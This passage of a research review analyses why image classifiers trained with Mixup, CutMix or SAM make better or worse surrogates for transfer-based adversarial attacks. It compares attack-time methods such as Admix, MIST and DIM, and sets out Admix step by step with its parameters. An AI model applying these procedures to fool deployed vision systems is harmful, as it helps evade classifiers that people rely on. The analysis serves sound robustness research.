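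Differences in accuracy don't explain the pattern. The SAM version of ViT-B/16 and the standard version of ViT-B/32 are almost equally accurate, at 80.2% and 80.7%, but their average success rates under PGD are 60.6% and 39.3%. The standard versions of the two models differ in accuracy by 3.8 points but transfer about equally well.

### Why this doesn't isolate Mixup

The standard and SAM versions differ in at least four ways: pretraining, Mixup, RandAugment and the optimiser. Any of these could affect transfer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of each.

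SAM is the most serious confounder, because it also improves surrogates trained without mixing. In Yechao Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette experiments, SAM raised the standard ResNet-50 surrogate's average success rate at 16/255 from 59.1% to 86.2%. That 27.1-point gain is larger than the gap between the two versions of ViT-B/16 (21.7 points) or ViT-B/32 (15.7 points). Gubri and colleagues also found a large gain from SAM on ImageNet. If SAM helps transformers as much as it helps ResNets, it could account for both gaps without any contribution from Mixup.

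Pretraining could matter too. The standard transformers were pretrained on a large dataset before being trained on ImageNet, while the SAM versions were not. The distribution-shift hypothesis proposes that surrogates align best with targets trained on similar data. If so, the extra data could make the standard transformers' gradients less similar to those of ImageNet classifiers, even without augmentation. RandAugment is a less likely cause, since it leaves each image with a single label, and Mao and colleagues found that rotations and colour changes had little effect on transfer to commercial services. But they tested those changes on ResNets, so their result is only a weak reason to rule out RandAugment here.

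The ResNet results don't help much in estimating how much of the difference between the two versions of ViT-B/16 is due to Mixup. The 7 points lost on ImageNet would be a third of that difference, while the 34 points lost on ImageNette would exceed it.

Yechao Zhang and colleagues use the comparison to support a broader claim, that a different training method can make a transformer a much better surrogate. The results support this claim and also show that the poor transfer of standard ViTs isn't an unavoidable consequence of the architecture. Measuring how much of that poor transfer comes from Mixup would require training a ViT from scratch with both SAM and Mixup and comparing it with the existing SAM version. Removing Mixup from the standard recipe would be a less clean test, because a transformer that depends on strong augmentation might become much less accurate without it. Either the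 lower accuracy or the absence of Mixup could then explain a change in transfer.

### Do existing attacks make poor use of transformers?

Naseer and colleagues offer a rival explanation, which Yechao Zhang and colleagues describe as complementary to their own. On this view, transformers could produce highly transferable perturbations, but existing attacks are too weak to find them. Poor transfer would then result from how the attacker uses the network rather than how it was trained.

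The DIM results give this some support. Switching from PGD to DIM raised the standard ViT-B/16's average from 38.9% to 66.9% with the same weights, a larger gain than switching to the SAM version while keeping PGD. Switching to DIM also raised the standard ViT-B/32's average by 26.4 points.

But a stronger attack also helps convolutional surrogates, so the gain isn't evidence of a problem specific to transformers. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterated FGSM on a ResNet-50 fooled 12 other models 21.7% of the time on average, and DIM fooled them 45.6% of the time. This 24-point gain is close to the 26 to 28 points for the standard ViTs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different targets, but it gives no sign that plain attacks understate transfer from a transformer much more than transfer from a ResNet.

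Attacks designed for transformers are more relevant. One of them, SETR, adds a shared classifier after each block of the network, so that the attacker can use the intermediate blocks as an ensemble instead of relying only on the final output. Others reduce extreme gradients inside the attention mechanism or drop some patches at each step. Wang and colleagues ran nine such attacks on a ViT without retraining it. Average success rates against the other models ranged from 42.9% to 73.6%, so the choice of attack can change the result by more than 30 points with the same surrogate. But they ran the plain attacks only on the ResNet-50, so we can't tell from their benchmark how much the specialised attacks gain over plain ones on the same ViT.

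Both explanations can be right. For ViT-B/16, changing only the attack added 28 points and changing only the surrogate added 22. Changing both added 49, almost the sum, which suggests that the two changes fix different problems. For ViT-B/32, the separate gains were 26 and 16 points, but the combined gain was only 34. In that case, the stronger attack seems to partly compensate for the standard surrogate's weakness. If some of that weakness comes from Mixup, this would fit the suspicion that stronger attacks narrowed the loss on ImageNet.

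### Old and new weights for the same architecture

An attacker who avoids transformers may still download a surrogate trained with mixing. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures, usually labelled v1 and v2. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) explains that v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet, often because of better training recipes, more augmentation or regularisation such as label smoothing. Torchvision's published settings for the v2 ResNet-50 weights include label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix.

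In the controlled experiments, label smoothing alone reduced transfer from a ResNet-50 on ImageNette by about as much as heavy mixing did. The newer weights could therefore be worse surrogates even if mixing did no harm. However, torchvision's mixing is probably milder than the heaviest setting in those experiments, and using the full ImageNet dataset may reduce the loss of transfer, as it seemed to for Dingcheng Yang and colleagues.

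Pairs of weights like these keep the architecture fixed and allow a test without any new training. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* uses such pairs to test whether higher ImageNet accuracy can hide a weakness on unfamiliar data. Its pairs cover ResNets of three depths, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet, MobileNets and an EfficientNet. Crafting perturbations on both members of each pair and testing them on the same targets would show whether perturbations from the newer weights transfer worse, and whether this holds outside the ResNet family. It would not identify the cause, because the training recipes differ in several ways.

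The choice of weights matters in practice because Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ones for evaluating attacks, on the grounds that the newer ResNets are more robust. They don't distinguish between using these networks as targets and as surrogates. The recommendation is sensible for targets, since a more robust network is a harder and more realistic test, but using the updated weights in a surrogate may make attacks transfer less well.

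### What benchmarks record about training

Wang and colleagues identify their undefended models by architecture but don't give a training recipe for each, or state which ResNet-50 weights produced their own tables. For all nine transformer attacks run on the unmodified ViT, the ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool of the four undefended convolutional targets. This is only weak evidence that it had the newer, more robust weights, because ResNet-50 is also a stronger network than VGG16 or MobileNetV2 under the older recipes.

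Some studies record more about their surrogates. For example, *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* trained surrogates of five convolutional architectures on ImageNet with the same 90-epoch schedule and reported the accuracy of each. Sharing a schedule removes one difference in training but doesn't make the networks equally good. The MobileNetV2 surrogate reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for torchvision's version, while the DenseNet-121 surrogate reached 77.0%, compared with 74.7%.

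To see how a missing recipe can distort a comparison of architectures, write $Q(a,r)$ for the success rate of a surrogate with architecture $a$ and recipe $r$. If a benchmark compares a ResNet trained without mixing to a ViT trained with it, the measured difference is

$$Q(\text{ResNet},\text{plain})-Q(\text{ViT},\text{mixed}) = \big[Q(\text{ResNet},\text{plain})-Q(\text{ViT},\text{plain})\big]+\big[Q(\text{ViT},\text{plain})-Q(\text{ViT},\text{mixed})\big].$$

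The first bracket is the effect of the architecture and the second is the effect of the recipe. A reader who knows only the architectures will attribute the whole difference to architecture. For example, if a ResNet had a 60% success rate against the six targets in the transformer experiment, it would look 21 points better than ViT-B/16 in a benchmark that used the standard weights, but no better in one that used the SAM weights.

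Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a more formal account of why architecture and recipe are hard to separate. They treat surrogates and targets as draws from two distributions of trained models. Let $R_S(\hat{x})$ and $R_T(\hat{x})$ be the average failure of a perturbed image $\hat{x}$ on each, scored from 0 to 1 by a loss $\ell$. The simplest version of their bound implies

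$$R_T(\hat{x}) \le R_S(\hat{x}) + \sup_{x'}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\ell(x')\big]\Big|,$$

where $x'$ ranges over perturbed images that already work well on the surrogates. The second term is the largest average disagreement between the two groups of models on such images. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, but it makes clear that any difference between the trained models can hurt transfer, whatever its source. Zheng and colleagues themselves point out that a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained on the same dataset differ in training strategy as well as architecture.

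Their method then groups surrogates by whether the network is convolutional or transformer-like and whether it was adversarially trained. They chose the first property because earlier work found that the two families have different weaknesses. If the transformers in that work were trained with Mixup or CutMix and the convolutional networks were not, the training could explain some of the difference. An attacker who wants varied surrogates might then get part of the benefit by training one architecture in several ways.

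An unrecorded training recipe can also change which attack looks best. On CIFAR-10 at the largest budget, PGD beat AutoAttack on standard surrogates but lost to it on heavily mixed ones. The effect was milder for the transformers, where DIM beat PGD by 26 points on the standard ViT-B/32 and by 18 points on the SAM version.

The problem is most visible where methods use their own surrogates. Wang and colleagues rank attacks that use their shared ResNet-50 and ViT surrogates alongside five methods that use specially trained ones, including SETR and the teacher-trained surrogate of Dingcheng Yang and colleagues. They warn against comparing attacks from different categories, but all five methods are in the same category as the attacks they are ranked against. A high rank for one of these methods could reflect a better idea for training surrogates or just a more favourable starting recipe. Running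 a plain attack on each special surrogate and on an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture would help distinguish these two explanations.

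## Why does mixing images during the attack help when mixing during training hurts?

Mixup and CutMix training change the surrogate's weights, which changes the direction of its gradients. An attack such as Admix does not change the weights and uses other images only to vary the points at which it computes the gradient. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) found that adding other images in this way raised average success against standard targets from 66.5% to 79.6%. The added images may steer the perturbation towards places where several decision boundaries meet, or averaging over them may smooth the gradient, but there is little evidence for either explanation.

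### Fitting a perturbation instead of a network

Mixup training and an attack with mixed inputs solve different problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta+\eta x',\,y)\big].$$

The attack changes only $\delta$. Here $x'$ is a randomly chosen image from another class, and $\eta$ is its weight.

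Wang, He and colleagues build on Lin and colleagues' comparison between crafting a perturbation and training a network. A perturbation that fools only the surrogate has overfitted to it, much as a network can overfit to its training images. Augmentation can reduce both kinds of overfitting. Mixup training helps a network generalise to new images, while mixing during the attack is meant to help a perturbation generalise to new networks, so success at one need not bring success at the other.

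### Admix step by step

Admix runs for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw three images at random from other classes.
2. Add each one, at a weight of 0.2, to the current perturbed image. Make five copies of each sum, with the pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.
3. Compute the loss gradient for all 15 copies, always using the original image's label, and average the results.
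4. Combine the average with the momentum from earlier steps, and move each pixel value by 1.6 levels in the direction of the sign.

Each copy has the form

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma\,(x+\eta x'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the brightness factor. In the earlier example, where a pixel is 200 in a cat picture and 100 in a dog picture, Mixup gave 170 and a split label. The brightest Admix copy has the value 220, and its label remains "cat" with full certainty. The dog picture has only a sixth of the total weight in Admix, whereas Mixup treats the two images alike and often gives the second one more.

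The darkened copies come from an earlier attack, the scale-invariant method (SIM). Admix without the added images is exactly SIM, so SIM is the fairest baseline. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the targets, for perturbations crafted on an Inception-v3.

| Attack | Surrogate itself | Three standard targets | Three adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 100.0 | 40.6 | 10.7 |
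| Momentum and plain Mixup | 71.8 | 41.4 | 11.4 |
| SIM | 100.0 | 66.5 | 26.8 |
| Admix | 100.0 | 79.6 | 32.5 |

Against standard targets, Admix gains 39.0 points over the momentum attack. The darkened copies account for 25.9 of those points and the added images for 13.1. Plain Mixup, which blends the inputs and labels as in training, barely changes transfer but makes the attack much worse at fooling the surrogate.

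Wang, He and colleagues suspect two causes: the second image takes up too much of the blend, and the mixed label adds an unhelpful term to the loss. For an attacked image with label $y$ and a second image with label $y'$, that loss is

$$\lambda L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)+(1-\lambda)L(\theta,\tilde{x},y').$$

Raising the second term pushes a cat picture away from "dog", although "dog" would be an acceptable wrong answer. The ablations support both suspicions. Mixing the labels made both Mixup and Admix work worse, but Admix with mixed labels still worked better than Mixup with or without them.

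Mixed labels therefore cause problems in both training and attacks. In training they change what the network learns, whereas in an attack the network is fixed and they only add a misleading component to its gradient.

### Mixing during the attack doesn't always help

The advantage of the added images is less clear when the attack also uses random resizing and translation. In the Admix experiments, adding images to this combination raised average success from an Inception-v3 surrogate from about 69% to 76%. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun et al., 2024) made the same comparison with different targets and found 81.8% success without the added images and 80.6% with them. Over all the surrogates in that paper, the added images lowered success against standard targets from 82.1% to 79.7% and raised it against adversarially trained ones from 77.4% to 78.2%. Mixing may add little once an attack varies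 its inputs in several other ways. Still, the best combination in the paper's exhaustive search over seven augmentations included Admix.

CutMix did much worse, reducing average success from 81.8% to 54.0% when added to the combination of scaling, resizing and translation. Its results were less poor in tests by Wang, He and colleagues, where it beat SIM against standard targets but lost to it against adversarially trained ones, and was well behind Admix on both. CutMix may do worse because the pasted patch hides part of the attacked image, so the mixed copy provides no gradient for the hidden pixels.

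### Do perturbations end up where decision boundaries meet?

*Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* (Wang and Yin, 2023) argues that the most transferable perturbations lie where the boundaries between several wrong classes meet. It illustrates this with points in a plane, grouped into three classes, and two accurate linear classifiers whose boundaries differ slightly. An attack on a class I point can cross the first classifier's boundary where the second still classifies the point correctly. Near the meeting point of classes II and III, both classifiers misclassify the attacked point. In this example, a momentum attack took a path that missed the meeting point, while Admix (without the darkened copies) moved closer to it.

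They reasoned that the small weight on the added image limits this steering, and designed an attack called MIST to remove the limit. MIST picks the attacked image's share of the blend at random between 0.2 and 0.8, so the other image can dominate. It also shifts the other image by a random amount and averages over 30 blends per step. For each attacked image, it uses only the part of the loss for that image's own label.

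The next table gives average success rates over seven ImageNet targets, three convolutional and four transformer-based, with a ResNet-18 surrogate.

| Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Momentum only | 48.4 |
| Admix without darkened copies | 56.3 |
| MIST without the random shift | 71.8 |
| MIST | 83.4 |

A small weight therefore isn't essential if the attack keeps the original label. Even when every blend was half and half, MIST without the shift succeeded 91.8% of the time against the convolutional targets, compared with 72.0% for the momentum attack. This is hard to reconcile with the Admix ablation, in which Mixup without mixed labels did worse than Admix. Averaging over 30 blends might make up for the larger weight, but Admix tended to transfer less well to standard targets when it added more than three images.

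These results show that MIST works, but they are weak evidence for the boundary explanation. The illustration has two dimensions, three classes and linear models, and Wang and Yin assume that deep networks behave similarly close to an image. MIST's success could also come from averaging over more varied inputs, since the random shift adds 11.6 points without bringing in more classes.

A more direct test would be to examine the surrogate's outputs for the finished adversarial examples. Two classes $j$ and $k$ meet where their outputs $z_j$ and $z_k$ are equal, so if the explanation is right, several wrong classes should have nearly equal outputs, and these outputs should be closer together with MIST than with the momentum attack.

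Wang, He and colleagues had proposed a simpler explanation, that the added image moves the input closer to a decision boundary, where the gradient is a better guide. They cite CutMix's poor results as support, because pasting a patch isn't guaranteed to move the input closer to a boundary. But CutMix also hides pixels, which could explain its results equally well.

Mixing during the attack may help even without images from other classes. Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, blend regions from transformed copies of the same image. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-121 target, their targeted attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the best earlier attack they tested. Their attack also changes how the step sizes adapt, so the gain can't be credited to mixing alone.

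### Does averaging smooth the gradient?

Zebin Yun and colleagues offer a different explanation. A surrogate's gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs because of quirks that the target doesn't share. Averaging the gradient over altered inputs should smooth out these changes and leave directions that are more likely to work on other networks.

They prove this for Gaussian noise. Let $g(x)$ be the input gradient, and suppose its length never exceeds $I$. If $Z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian values and $\sigma$ sets the noise level, the averaged gradient is $\hat{g}(x)=\mathbb{E}[g(x+\sigma Z)]$. Its rate of change along any unit vector $u$ satisfies

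$$\left\|\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\sigma Z)\,(Z\cdot u)\big]\right\|_2 \le \frac{I}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}|Z\cdot u| = \frac{I}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} .$$

Stronger noise therefore guarantees a smoother gradient. (The paper has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator because of an error in the last integral.) Another theorem extends the result to other additive noise whose probability density has no sharp changes.

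The added image in Admix resembles additive noise because it doesn't depend on the perturbation. But three images drawn from a finite collection don't have a smooth density, and the average of three shifted copies of $g$ can change as fast as $g$ itself. Zebin Yun and colleagues acknowledge they can't confirm that all their augmentations meet the theorem's conditions.

Their experimental evidence comes from one Inception-v3 surrogate. Attacks whose gradients were more similar from one step to the next tended to transfer better. Gaussian noise produced the most similar gradients but transferred slightly less well than a combination whose gradients were less similar, so gradient similarity can't be the only factor.

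Jiang and Chen's measurements cast doubt on whether Admix smooths the gradient in practice. They computed an attack's gradient twice with independent random draws and scored how closely the two results agreed, with 1 being perfect agreement. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the score was 0.974 without any added method and 0.583 with Admix. All eight attack settings they tried lowered agreement on all three surrogates, including a standard ResNet-50. The theorem concerns an average over infinitely many draws, but a real attack uses only a few, and their randomness can outweigh the smoothing.

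Mixup and CutMix training turned the surrogate's gradients away from those of standard targets. If the smoothing explanation is right, averaging gradients during the attack would instead start with a standard surrogate's better-aligned gradients and remove some of their noise.

### The benefit depends on how the surrogate was trained

An attack-time transformation that helps with one surrogate can hurt with another. Jiang and Chen call their example the Scissors Effect because the success rates for two kinds of surrogate move apart as the attacker resizes and pads the image more often. Resizing and padding at every step raised average success over four ImageNet targets from 44.0% to 58.6% with a standard ResNet-50 surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

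They also compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. The target was Swin-B, a vision transformer.

| Perturbation size in training | Success without resizing (%) | Success with resizing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 |

Against a second transformer, ViT-B, resizing had no clear effect on surrogates trained with perturbations of 0.5/255 or 1/255, but it reduced success for surrogates trained with larger perturbations. The effect was also much smaller on CIFAR-10 and almost absent on CIFAR-100.

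Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing harms the attack by moving the gradient away from its original direction, but helps when averaging over resized images removes noise. The change in direction is similar for both kinds of surrogate, while the noise reduction depends on how noisy the original gradient is. For the standard ResNet-50, averaging over 20 resized versions left about 6% of the original gradient's noise variance. For the adversarially trained one, the variance rose by 38% because the random resizing added more noise than averaging removed. At least one surrogate doesn't fit this explanation. The one trained at 8/255 had noisy gradients, like a standard network, but resizing still reduced its success by 6.6 points.

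The reversal applies to resizing and may not extend to mixing. In a separate comparison against Swin-B, Admix had a slightly higher success rate than the momentum attack with both the adversarially trained surrogate (44.3% compared with 42.2%) and the standard one (25.6% compared with 23.9%). Adding resizing to Admix lowered the rate to 41.1% with the adversarially trained surrogate and raised it to 27.3% with the standard one. Admix's gains are small for a test on 1,000 images, but they give no sign that mixing hurts transfer from an adversarially trained surrogate.

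None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a surrogate with Mixup or CutMix, so they can't show whether mixing during the attack would recover the transfer lost in training. The closest results come from Wang and Yin, who ran Admix and MIST on four transformer-based surrogates. Such networks are often trained with Mixup or CutMix, but Wang and Yin don't say how theirs were trained or compare them with versions trained without mixing. MIST still transferred better than the other attacks on these surrogates, but Admix transferred less well than random resizing, which wasn't the case on the convolutional surrogates. This change in Admix's ranking could be due to the training, the architecture or both.

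Admix would probably help a Mixup surrogate less than a standard one, for two reasons. First, a network trained on blends should respond more evenly to an added image, so the attack would have less varied gradients to average. Second, averaging can't correct a consistent shift in the gradient's direction, and the comparison of matched surrogates and targets suggests that Mixup causes one. Admix might therefore improve a Mixup surrogate without making it as effective as a standard one.
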